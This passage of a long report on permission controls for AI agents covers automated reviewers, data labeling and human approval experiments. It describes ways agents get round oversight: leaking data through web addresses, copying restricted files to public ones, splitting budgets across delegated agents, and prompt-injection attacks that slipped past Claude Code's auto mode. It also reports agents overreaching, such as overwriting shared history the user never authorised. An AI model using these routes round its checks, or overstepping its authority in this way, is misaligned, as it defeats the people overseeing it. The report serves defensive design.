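The monitor needs good records. It caught only 63.8% of cumulative violations when part of the event record was missing, and when the cases it could not judge were blocked, only 76.7% of harmless work was completed. The 120 test points were scripted variants of 24 basic scenarios, so they are less varied than 120 separate scenarios would be.

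False alerts could be a bigger problem in practice than in this test, where half the cases were violations. The monitor raised five false alerts in 120 harmless cases, or about 4%. If one action in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alert in 48 would be real. That may be tolerable if an alert sends the action to a person, but a nuisance if every alert stops the work.

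### Operations that overlap

Giving each operation its own row in a table assumes that each action belongs in only one row. Emptying a file is a change, but it destroys the contents as thoroughly as deleting the file. In RMACD's table, treating this action as a change instead of a deletion lowers the oversight level only for internal data, because the two operations have the same level in every other column.

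Copying causes more trouble because it consists of a read and an addition. An agent can therefore copy a restricted file into a public one without the elevated approval that moving the file requires.

Even reading can send data out. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain a customer's name or a password. Fetching a public page would be automatic because it counts as reading public data. An agent could therefore read the confidential list, which would create a log entry, and then leak it through web addresses without triggering a notification. For this reason, Kim and colleagues treat every web request as a possible outflow of data. They mention OpenAI agents that posted on a public wiki and contacted one another despite having read-only web access.

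The remedy is to judge an action by its effects instead of its name. FLOWSH holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes. Before any change becomes permanent, it can check which files the command created, modified or deleted. A company with a similar layer could add a rule that counts removing most of a file as a deletion. Web requests need to be checked before they are sent, because nobody can take back a request once a server has received it.

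Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may read, where it may send them and what it may change. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the policy before running the tool. The check will miss any effect the contract omits, and the contract goes out of date whenever the tool's maker changes how the tool works.

### One record or a million

M(read, confidential) sets the same oversight whether an agent reads one customer's record or a million. But reading a million could cause a much larger loss and is less likely to be legitimate, since few support requests require the whole database.

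Label propagation doesn't help here, because the highest label among a million internal records is still internal, even if together they reveal something that no single record does. For example, one employee's telephone extension is barely sensitive, but a complete staff directory is useful to a fraudster.

The usual response is to limit quantity. The cap on queries per minute in RMACD's sample profile limits only speed, so a company also needs a limit on the total. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that sits between agents and a database, counts the distinct facts it has released, and refuses queries once the count reaches a limit. The paper also tested the same queries against ordinary rules about who may see which rows. Those rules admitted every query because they keep no running total.

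*ToolFence* (2026) sets limits for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate model draws up a plan using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The plan limits how many times the agent may call each tool and specifies where sensitive arguments may come from. For a payment tool, the plan could allow one call and require the recipient to come from the user's request, not from an email that the agent reads later. Outside text can't influence the plan because the planning model is never given any, but the limits may be wrong if that model misinterprets the request.

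Budgets fail if each agent has its own. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two others, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, and the company gets two items. A retry can cause the same problem if the first order went through but the confirmation was lost. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the budget before acting. Checking the balance and making the reservation have to be a single step, or two agents could reserve the same last item.

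### Fewer combinations

A company can avoid many dangerous sequences by giving each agent fewer tools. With ten tools there are 90 ordered pairs of different tools, and with five there are 20. An agent that can read the customer list but can't create public files or contact outside servers has no way to publish the list, however many steps it takes.

Some agents need both abilities, though not necessarily in the same session. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps each session's history outside the agent's reach and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. A company could prohibit "read confidential, then add public", for example. This works only if the list of combinations is complete, so a company that overlooked leaks through web addresses would still be exposed. The system must also check actions one at a time, or two agents working in parallel could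 each supply half of a combination.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses a shorter list. It adopts the Agents Rule of Two, which allows a session at most two of three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for contacting outsiders or changing things. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the tool that introduced it, because the agent may still have the data. FLOWSH's results on office tasks give this rule some support, since every run that failed without an approver was in a task that mixed untrusted and confidential data.

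*ChainCaps* (2026) attaches the limits to the data. Each value carries a set of permitted destinations, such as one folder or one web address, and the set can shrink as tools process the value but never grow. The customer list might start with permission to reach only the billing folder. This is more precise than the label "confidential", but someone has to choose the destinations for every source.

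### Labels that only rise

Propagation can raise a label but never lower it, so labels tend to drift upwards. The high-water mark, an access scheme from 1969, had this fault. If someone consulted an unclassified dictionary while writing a top secret report, the dictionary became top secret.

If the enforcement point treats anything an agent writes as possibly containing anything it has read in the session, the level for an ordinary public file depends on what the agent has already read. This would severely affect a company using RMACD's table.

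| Most sensitive data read so far | Add a public file | Change a public file |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Notification | Approval |
| Internal | Approval | Approval |
| Confidential | Elevated approval | Elevated approval |
| Restricted | Elevated approval | Prohibited |

Suppose a support agent handles 100 reports a day. For each report, it reads one file and then opens a ticket, and one file in 20 is confidential. If it works in a single session, the chance that it has read something confidential is 40% after ten files and 92% after 50. An average of about 81 of the day's 100 tickets would need a senior approver. If the company instead starts a new session for each report and discards the agent's memory in between, only about five would.

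*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this drift label creep and simulates it in teams of 5 to 20 agents. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the share of tool calls with a sensitive label, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But more agents also meant more connections to monitor, and even an ideal arrangement for each task didn't eliminate the creep. The simulation used abstract tasks and no language models, and it assumed that nobody could lower a label. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, every piece of data carries every label, so tracking labels is useless. That paper recommends adding flow labels to least privilege, not replacing it with them.

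Some of the burden comes from combining propagation with RMACD's add row, which requires elevated approval for any new confidential file. Bell and LaPadula's rules would let the agent save a confidential summary in a confidential folder without approval, because the information stays equally protected. A company that propagates labels could similarly relax the approval requirement for additions that stay at the same sensitivity, and reserve senior approvers for data moving to a lower one. Those approvers would then decide whether to lower a label, which software can't determine from the labels alone.

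## Accuracy tests: sorting and reviewing actions by machine

A matrix works only if tools and files are labeled correctly. A company with hundreds of tools and millions of files will want software to assign the labels. If the software gets the operation right 90% of the time and the data class right 85% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, it will find the right cell about 77% of the time.

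### Labels from the tools' makers

The easiest labels to get come from the makers of the tools. The Model Context Protocol has optional fields in which a maker can declare that a tool only reads data, or that it can destroy data. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted these declarations on 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry. The field for destructive tools was filled in on 65.8% of them, but most of those entries were on read-only tools, where the field has no meaning. Only 12.9% of all tools had an entry that an enforcement point could use.

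Simple software is a poor substitute for these missing labels. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that flags a tool as possibly destructive if its code or description meets certain criteria, such as containing particular verbs. It missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 software projects whose tools they had listed in full.

Language models did better on the tools that the program had flagged. Two models from different companies agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of 366 cases. Two people then labeled a sample of 60, and their joint answer matched the models' answer for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In every disagreement, the models called an action destructive and the people judged it reversible or harmless, so the models' errors were on the cautious side.

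### A test on 538 tools

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) contains the most direct test of labeling for a permission table. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers. Three people independently labeled 120 of the tools, a set chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They recorded what each tool does (such as read, create, delete, send or spend), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anything outside the user's environment. A tool could have several action labels.

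The three people agreed closely. On scales where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.88 for actions and 0.89 for the other two questions. Yan then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same information the people had: each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan refined the instructions on 20 of the tools, then tested the model on the other 100.

| What the model had to match | Agreement with the human labels |
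|---|---|
| The tool's main action | 90.0% |
| The tool's exact set of actions | 69.0% |
| Data sensitivity | 77.8% |
| Effects beyond the user's environment | 86.9% |

The gap between the first two rows matters because a tool's secondary action can be riskier than its main one. For example, a tool that edits a calendar entry may also email everyone invited. If a model labeled the tool only as an edit, the label would match the main action, but the agent could then send emails under the rule for edits.

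Searching for keywords such as "delete" was nearly as good as the model at identifying the main action, with 78.3% agreement across all 120 tools. But it matched the exact set for only 43.3% of tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. A company that needs only a rough first sorting could start with keywords but would miss many secondary effects.

These scores probably understate how well the model would do on an ordinary collection of tools, since Yan chose many hard cases. But they could also overstate it, because people labeled the tools from the makers' descriptions without running them. If a description left out that a tool deletes files, the human label would be wrong too, and the model would get credit for matching it. Yan didn't test descriptions written to deceive the model.

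Yan also had the model label ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but the action labels for five of the difficult ones varied between runs. Storing the first answer makes the enforcement point consistent, though it may preserve a bad label. The model's stated confidence was little help in finding these cases, as only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold for human review. A company could instead label each tool several times and have someone check those whose labels change.

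### Why a label that is too low is worse

Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. With the model's labels, the rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced the share of covered tools that could pass without review to 11%, but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

As Saltzer and Schroeder observed of access rules, people notice mistakes that block work but may miss those that allow too much. A registry stores one label per tool, so a deletion tool registered as a read would skip approval on every call. A few labels that are too low can therefore affect a large share of an agent's actions.

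RMACD's table shows which of these errors are most dangerous. There are 16 ways to mistake an operation for the next less risky one, and nine of them lower oversight. In four of the nine, the agent no longer has to wait for a person. These four are changes to public data, additions to internal data, and moves of confidential or restricted data. There are 15 ways to label data one class too low. Eleven of them lower oversight, but only two let the agent act without waiting for a person. A company should therefore check its tool labels before its file labels, which is also less work because it has far fewer tools than files.

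Treating every unlabeled tool as dangerous avoids most labels that understate risk, but it causes many more approval prompts. Yao and colleagues paired sampled tools with 25 applications that connect agents to tools, and found that 60.7% of the pairs with a destructive tool had no approval step by default. That share would fall to 5.4% if the applications asked for approval for every tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. However, the share of pairs triggering a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% among tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive. Treating a new tool as dangerous is a sensible default, but a company should replace that default with a checked label before the prompts exhaust its approvers.

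### Why a shell command fits no single row

Many agents can type commands into a shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system. A tool registry lists the shell as one tool, but commands typed into it can read a file, move it, download a program or erase a disk. The enforcement point therefore has to examine each command. If a company registered the shell as a deletion tool, the agent would need approval to list a folder, and if it registered the shell as a reading tool, the agent could erase the folder without approval.

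*CARE* sorts commands into nine risk classes, from read-only to destructive, by looking up a command's first word in a list of about 250. The "find" command is in the read-only class because people mostly use it to search for files, but it can also run another program on every file it finds, including a program that deletes them. "Sed" usually prints an edited copy of a text but can overwrite the original, and "tar" packs files together but can also pass their contents to another program. *CARE* has seven sets of extra rules for commands like these.

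No list can cover every command, since anyone can write a new program and give it any name. *CARE* assigns unlisted commands a risk weight of 0.35 out of 1, slightly below the 0.40 it assigns to downloading from the internet. A company following the principle of fail-safe defaults would instead require approval for unlisted commands.

Even a perfect list of commands wouldn't be enough to sort actions, because one line can combine several commands. A single tool call could read a customer file, send it to a server and delete the original, so it would belong in at least three rows of the matrix. If the line runs a script, its effects depend on the script's contents, so the enforcement point has to inspect those too.

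### Labeling documents by sensitivity

Companies have long used pattern matching to find sensitive files, and it works well for data with a fixed format, such as card numbers. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) used 1,000 documents to compare 48 patterns with a language model trained for the task. The patterns classified 52.7% of the documents correctly, and the model 95.0%. The patterns identified 84% of the documents containing passwords or similar credentials but none of the medical or confidential ones, because a diagnosis can be worded in many ways. Despite its higher overall score, the model was right for only 68% of the medical documents, which many companies would restrict.

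*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could tell whether a document was under a formal access restriction, using 16,000 US diplomatic cables that officials had classified when they wrote them. The most accurate model, BERT, a small language model from 2018, was right 89.1% of the time. It missed 13.3% of the sensitive cables and wrongly marked about 8% of the rest as sensitive, a figure calculated from the other published results.

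About half of the cables in that test were sensitive, but the share in a company's archive may be much lower. Suppose 5,000 of a company's 100,000 files are sensitive. At the same error rates, the model would correctly mark about 4,300 of them and miss nearly 700, but it would also mark about 7,700 files that aren't sensitive. Under RMACD's table, the agent would then face unnecessarily strict rules on those 7,700 files.

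Zainab and colleagues also found that classification markings left in the text can inflate a classifier's accuracy. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 99.0% on the original cables, many of which still contained markings such as "(C)" for confidential at the start of a paragraph. It scored 86.3% on the set with the markings removed. A company buying such software should test it on its own unmarked files, since those are the ones that need labels.

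Sorting documents into several tiers is closer to what a matrix needs. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, had six language models label 105 invented documents from a medical clinic, using seven tiers. Depending on the model and its settings, 78% to 86% of the tiers they assigned were right. However, 90 of the documents were of a type that always belonged to the same tier, which made the task easier. Most of the errors were on records that held both clinical and financial information.

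The models were much less reliable when they had to list which jobs at the clinic should have access to each document. Their lists were exactly right for 23% to 80% of documents. When Thornton and colleagues ran the same requests five times, 13 to 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed between runs. Larger models weren't consistently better, and taking a majority vote of the five runs didn't reliably help. Thornton and colleagues argue that a document's text shows what it contains, but the clinic has to decide who should see it.

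One good reason to define the columns of a matrix by content is that software has some chance of recognising a file that contains a diagnosis, but much less chance of recognising one that is "for the finance team only" unless someone has written that on the file.

People find vague tiers difficult too. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, a reviewer and a language model rated the data sensitivity of 60 office tasks as low, medium or high, and they agreed on only 60%. Most of the disagreements involved the medium tier. The reviewer then rechecked all 24 disagreements, keeping the human rating in 17 and accepting the model's in six. By contrast, Yan's three labelers agreed closely on whether a tool handled health, login, financial, location or personal communication data. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that a company should give its staff a list of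 the specific kinds of data in each tier.

How often people mislabel real company files is less clear. Thornton and colleagues had a single annotator, so they couldn't separate the models' errors from ordinary human disagreement. Zainab and colleagues treated the officials' classifications as correct, so they would have counted the software as wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with an official.

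### Predicting permissions

Another approach skips the labels and predicts what the user would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant would share with a tool, participants could agree or refuse, permanently or just once. Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicts the permanent decisions from a person's earlier answers and the answers of similar people.

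The system was right 85.1% of the time. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the requests. Across all requests, it granted 15.2% of those that participants had permanently refused. That error rate would be too high for passport numbers or bank details, which were among the data that participants disagreed about most.

Accuracy fell to 66.9% when there were no earlier answers from the user. Participants had agreed to 69.3% of the requests in the data, so a program that always answered yes would have done slightly better. Answers about one to four of the user's earlier tasks raised accuracy to 77.7%. The test left out every case in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again next time, and those may well be the hardest to predict.

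Even perfect predictions of people's choices would reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data for its task, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A company could use predictions to draft an agent's profile, but someone should check the draft against what the agent needs.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping* bases permissions on the task instead of the user's past choices. It provides 600 invented requests from staff at a fictional software company, each labeled with the fewest permissions an agent would need to do the job. The requests are intended for training a classifier that issues permissions for one task at a time. The confidence required would depend on the risk, so it would be high for reading a database or emailing outsiders and lower for reading the company's internal wiki.

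Expected losses explain why the thresholds should differ. Let p be the probability that the task needs a permission, C the loss from granting it when the task doesn't need it, and B the loss from withholding it when the task does. Granting has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)C < pB, or p > C / (B + C). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 95% if a wrong grant is 19 times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

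A language model wrote the dataset's permission labels, and a person independently labeled 60 of the tasks to check them. Taking the person's labels as correct, the rate of unnecessary grants was 1.3% and the rate of missing permissions was 8.1%. The same person then reviewed the disagreements and decided that half were their own errors, which reduced the rates to 0.2% and 4.4%. The first pair of rates is safer to rely on, because the person had seen the model's reasons by the time of the review. Neither pair measures how well a classifier trained on the data would perform.

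Writing the requests also exposed gaps in the fictional company's rules. In 46 cases, a plausible task needed a permission that the employee's department didn't allow. Changes to the rules, including some that clarified which tasks staff should send elsewhere, reduced the number to three. A company could test a permission matrix this way before deployment by collecting realistic requests and checking which ones the matrix would block or delay.

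### The automated reviewer as a level of oversight

An automated reviewer is a level of oversight between logging and human approval. Like a human approver, and unlike a log, it can stop an action before it does harm. But no person agrees to the action, and the reviewing model may misunderstand a request and let the action through. RMACD has no such level. The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a detailed example of one.

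Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Harmless tools and user rules:** tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, run without review. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
- **Edits within the project:** the agent can change files in the project it is working on, because the user can inspect the edits and reverse them.
- **Everything else:** shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the automated reviewer.

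These tiers depend on the operation and its location, with no separate column for data sensitivity. The file-reading tool therefore runs without review even if the file contains passwords, though an attempt to send them elsewhere would go to the reviewer. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost any action bypass review.

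The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If an action is flagged, the model considers it again and reasons before deciding. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

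Anthropic gives the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, withholding the agent's explanations and the tools' results. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it also saw the explanations and results. It missed the least overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic's error rates from March 2026 show what each stage contributes.

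| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, because it comes from cases where the agent was trying to help and went too far. It is also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

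In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user's request to clean up a proposed code change didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic hadn't found a change to the instructions that fixed this without causing worse problems elsewhere.

These rates are good enough for many cells. In the earlier $10,000 deletion example, with harmless deletions worth $50 each, the expected cost per request would be about $1.90 with the automated reviewer, plus a little computing, and $3 with a person who catches 90% of harmful requests. But if a wrong deletion costs $1 million, the expected cost is about $170 with the automated reviewer and $102 with the person, so the extra accuracy is worth the person's time.

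#### The August 2026 results

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several changes since March. The most important for a permission matrix is the hard deny, a category of action that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who still wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add their own hard denies.

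A hard deny resembles RMACD's prohibited level but is less reliable, because the reviewer is a language model that must first classify the action as belonging to the denied category. An enforcement point that blocks a tool by name doesn't depend on that classification. For actions that must never happen, a company should also withhold the tool or the credentials.

Anthropic also gave the reviewer more information about the agent's surroundings. Before the agent uploads code, the reviewer's input now includes whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. RMACD's evaluator can't make this distinction.

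Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested these defences by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo tested it again with new attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version would have missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

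The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agent to do unprompted, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday use. It also doesn't show that the 17% rate for overreach has improved, because an attack that steals data may be easier to recognise than a helpful agent that deletes slightly too much.

Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when the models ran without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of what the automated reviewer adds.

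The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative on that point. With its GPT-5.6 Sol model, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automated reviewer.

A perfect score on 72 scenarios is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4% on similar ones. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and an attacker who studied auto mode might do better. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a security researcher's report of an attack that usually got past auto mode.

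Ambiguity in ordinary requests may be a more common problem than attacks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that three products' automated reviewers approved most out-of-scope actions when requests left the scope unstated. When the scope was explicit, the reviewers made far fewer wrong approvals and wrong refusals. A company can apply this by having staff state whose files an agent may touch and in which system.

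#### Which cells suit an automated reviewer

Automated review is best suited to cells where actions are frequent and a single mistake is tolerable. The support agent, for example, handles 100 tickets a day. If an automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, staff would have to deal with about one ticket every two or three days. The 0.4% rate comes from coding, so the company should first run the reviewer on its own tickets without letting it block anything, and compare its decisions with a person's.

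In the strictest cells, an automated reviewer is more useful as a first check before a human approver than as a replacement for one. In the example with a $1 million loss, using both would reduce the expected cost per request from $102 to about $19 if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes probably aren't entirely independent, since a misleading request can fool both. But if the mistakes overlapped only partly, the saving would still be large compared with the small cost of the automated check.

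## Experiments: how well people approve agent actions

Eleven of the twenty cells in the RMACD table rely on a person to stop a bad action. The cost estimates so far mostly assume that this person catches 90% of harmful requests. Three experiments published between August and November 2026 measured people's catch rates, which ranged from 13.6% to about 76%.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

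Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, and approved or refused permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

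The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row suggests that a human approver will catch little of what an automated reviewer misses. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people too, and adding the human check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

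The experiment also measured approval fatigue, the tendency to approve with less thought as prompts accumulate. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the decline could have occurred because people who approved quickly got through more prompts than careful readers.

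Fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Turan's simulation starts with a reviewer who never makes mistakes and then tires, so it probably overstates what a company would gain by only sending fewer prompts. In the earlier $10,000 deletion example, approval was worth its cost only if the approver caught more than 20% of harmful requests, and even the fresh testers caught only about 17%.

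Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, which it published when announcing that automated review would become the default for many of its customers. It also reported only how the testers and the reviewer handled dangerous commands, and not how often each refused harmless ones in the same sessions, which a full comparison would include.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, despite the 13.6% catch rate in the experiment. An engineer expecting one particular change to a familiar system is in a much better position to review it than a tester responding to a fiftieth prompt, but the experiment didn't measure how well such an engineer would do.

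### What browser and phone warnings showed

Security researchers studied similar problems long before AI agents. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and ran a laboratory study. At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation so that users could cancel. In the study, 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

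Wang and colleagues compare agents' approval prompts to warnings about insecure websites, which they say people click through more than 90% of the time. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a field study of more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings, found lower rates. People clicked through 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33.0% of warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

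False alarms probably explain some of these differences. Nearly all the warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites were correct, but harmless sites with faulty settings triggered many identity warnings. The gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters too. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through warnings about the most common identity error 81.8% of the time, typically within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, they did so 57.4% of the time and took about a second longer.

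In a study of browser warnings, more people got past Chrome's warning about a malicious site than Firefox's, even though Chrome's required two clicks and Firefox's required one. Adding "Are you sure?" to an approval prompt may therefore achieve little. People also rarely opened extra information. They clicked the help button on 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details". An approver's main screen should therefore show everything needed for the decision.

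The browser research also gives reason to think real developers would do better than Anthropic's testers. In laboratory studies of a similar Firefox warning, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through, compared with 33% of people in ordinary use. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they clicked because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The warning's wording changed between the laboratory studies and the measurement of ordinary use, so the laboratory setting may not account for the whole gap.

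### Asking people to set rules in advance

If people judge individual prompts badly, they might do better by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which involved sorting email, getting to an airport and wrapping up travel plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary for those tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

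The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval:** 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- **Automated review:** a model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. It never blocked an action itself. There were 44 people in this group.
- **Standing rules:** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

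| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant had to decide | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1). They also did worse than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from zero.

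Most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so people had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Participants often changed their minds between a general question and a specific request. Before the task, Yan asked them about two examples in each category. Participants' own rules later required their approval for 56 overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of them.

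People with standing rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they had to judge, compared with 40% among those who judged every action. The reason for this is less clear. Selection could explain some of the difference, because "never" rules automatically blocked some of the actions that strict participants would have refused. But it can't explain all of it, because even if those blocks count as refusals, 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Participants may have relaxed because they thought their rules already protected them, but the experiment didn't test this.

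People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group with the weakest protection. A company therefore shouldn't take satisfied users as evidence that its approval process works.

After the initial random assignment, Yan added 19 people to the standing-rules group to bring it closer in size to the others, which meant the groups were not fully random. In the original random sample, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

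Some approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes. In the per-action group, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would welcome that. Wang and colleagues defend human approval partly by arguing that only users can say what they want. A real user who knowingly approves $12 of travel insurance has authorised the purchase, even if the original request didn't mention it.

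Even without the airport call, people with standing rules approved 61% of the overreach they had to judge, compared with 32% for people under per-action approval. Participants were also playing a role, and might have guarded their own messages and bank records more closely.

### What this means for a table full of approval cells

An approval cell postpones the decision until the agent proposes an action, so it can be less strict than it looks. In Yan's per-action group, 40% of overreach got through. If an approval cell had the same results, the log would show that a person had agreed to each of those actions. Before adopting a table, a company could run it against a week of past agent activity and count the prompts each cell would have produced. Yan similarly suggests showing users examples of the actions an "ask" rule would send them, with an estimate of how often it would do so.

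The company could then try to replace some approval cells with firmer rules. In Yan's experiment, answering "never" for private information would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking anything useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". The other categories mixed necessary actions with overreach, so no single answer would have worked. "Never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in total.

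Narrower rules can avoid some of this conflict. For example, a support agent could need approval to email anyone except the employee who reported the problem. Yan suggests that the software propose such a rule after a user has approved several messages to the same recipient, and that the user then confirm it. Confirming should require some thought, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns.

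For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. RMACD has no such level. A countdown would fall between notification and approval, since the action waits for a person but goes ahead if nobody responds. It would be unsafe for permanent deletions, because the approver's absence would count as consent.

Rules set by an organisation may work better than those in the experiment. Yan's participants wrote rules for themselves and could choose "ask" to leave each decision for later. In a company, a security team usually writes the rules and other staff answer the prompts. The team can prohibit an action that a busy employee would be tempted to approve, and the employee can't reverse that on the spot.

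A security team can also study past incidents and the records of many agents, whereas Yan's participants saw two examples per category. The team can use narrower categories too, and most people would find it easier to rule out "delete restricted data" than "delete something".

Having one group write the rules and another answer the prompts may not help, however. A central team knows less about each task, so its prohibitions may block useful work and lead staff to look for ways around them. Organisations may also favour "ask" as a compromise when departments disagree. The RMACD table, designed for organisations, has far more approval cells than prohibited ones. An experiment that separates the two roles would show whether doing so helps.

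### What an approval screen should show

In the third experiment, Hossain and colleagues kept the decision the same and varied the screen people saw. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. One example is the earlier request to send an auditor raw invoice rows instead of totals.

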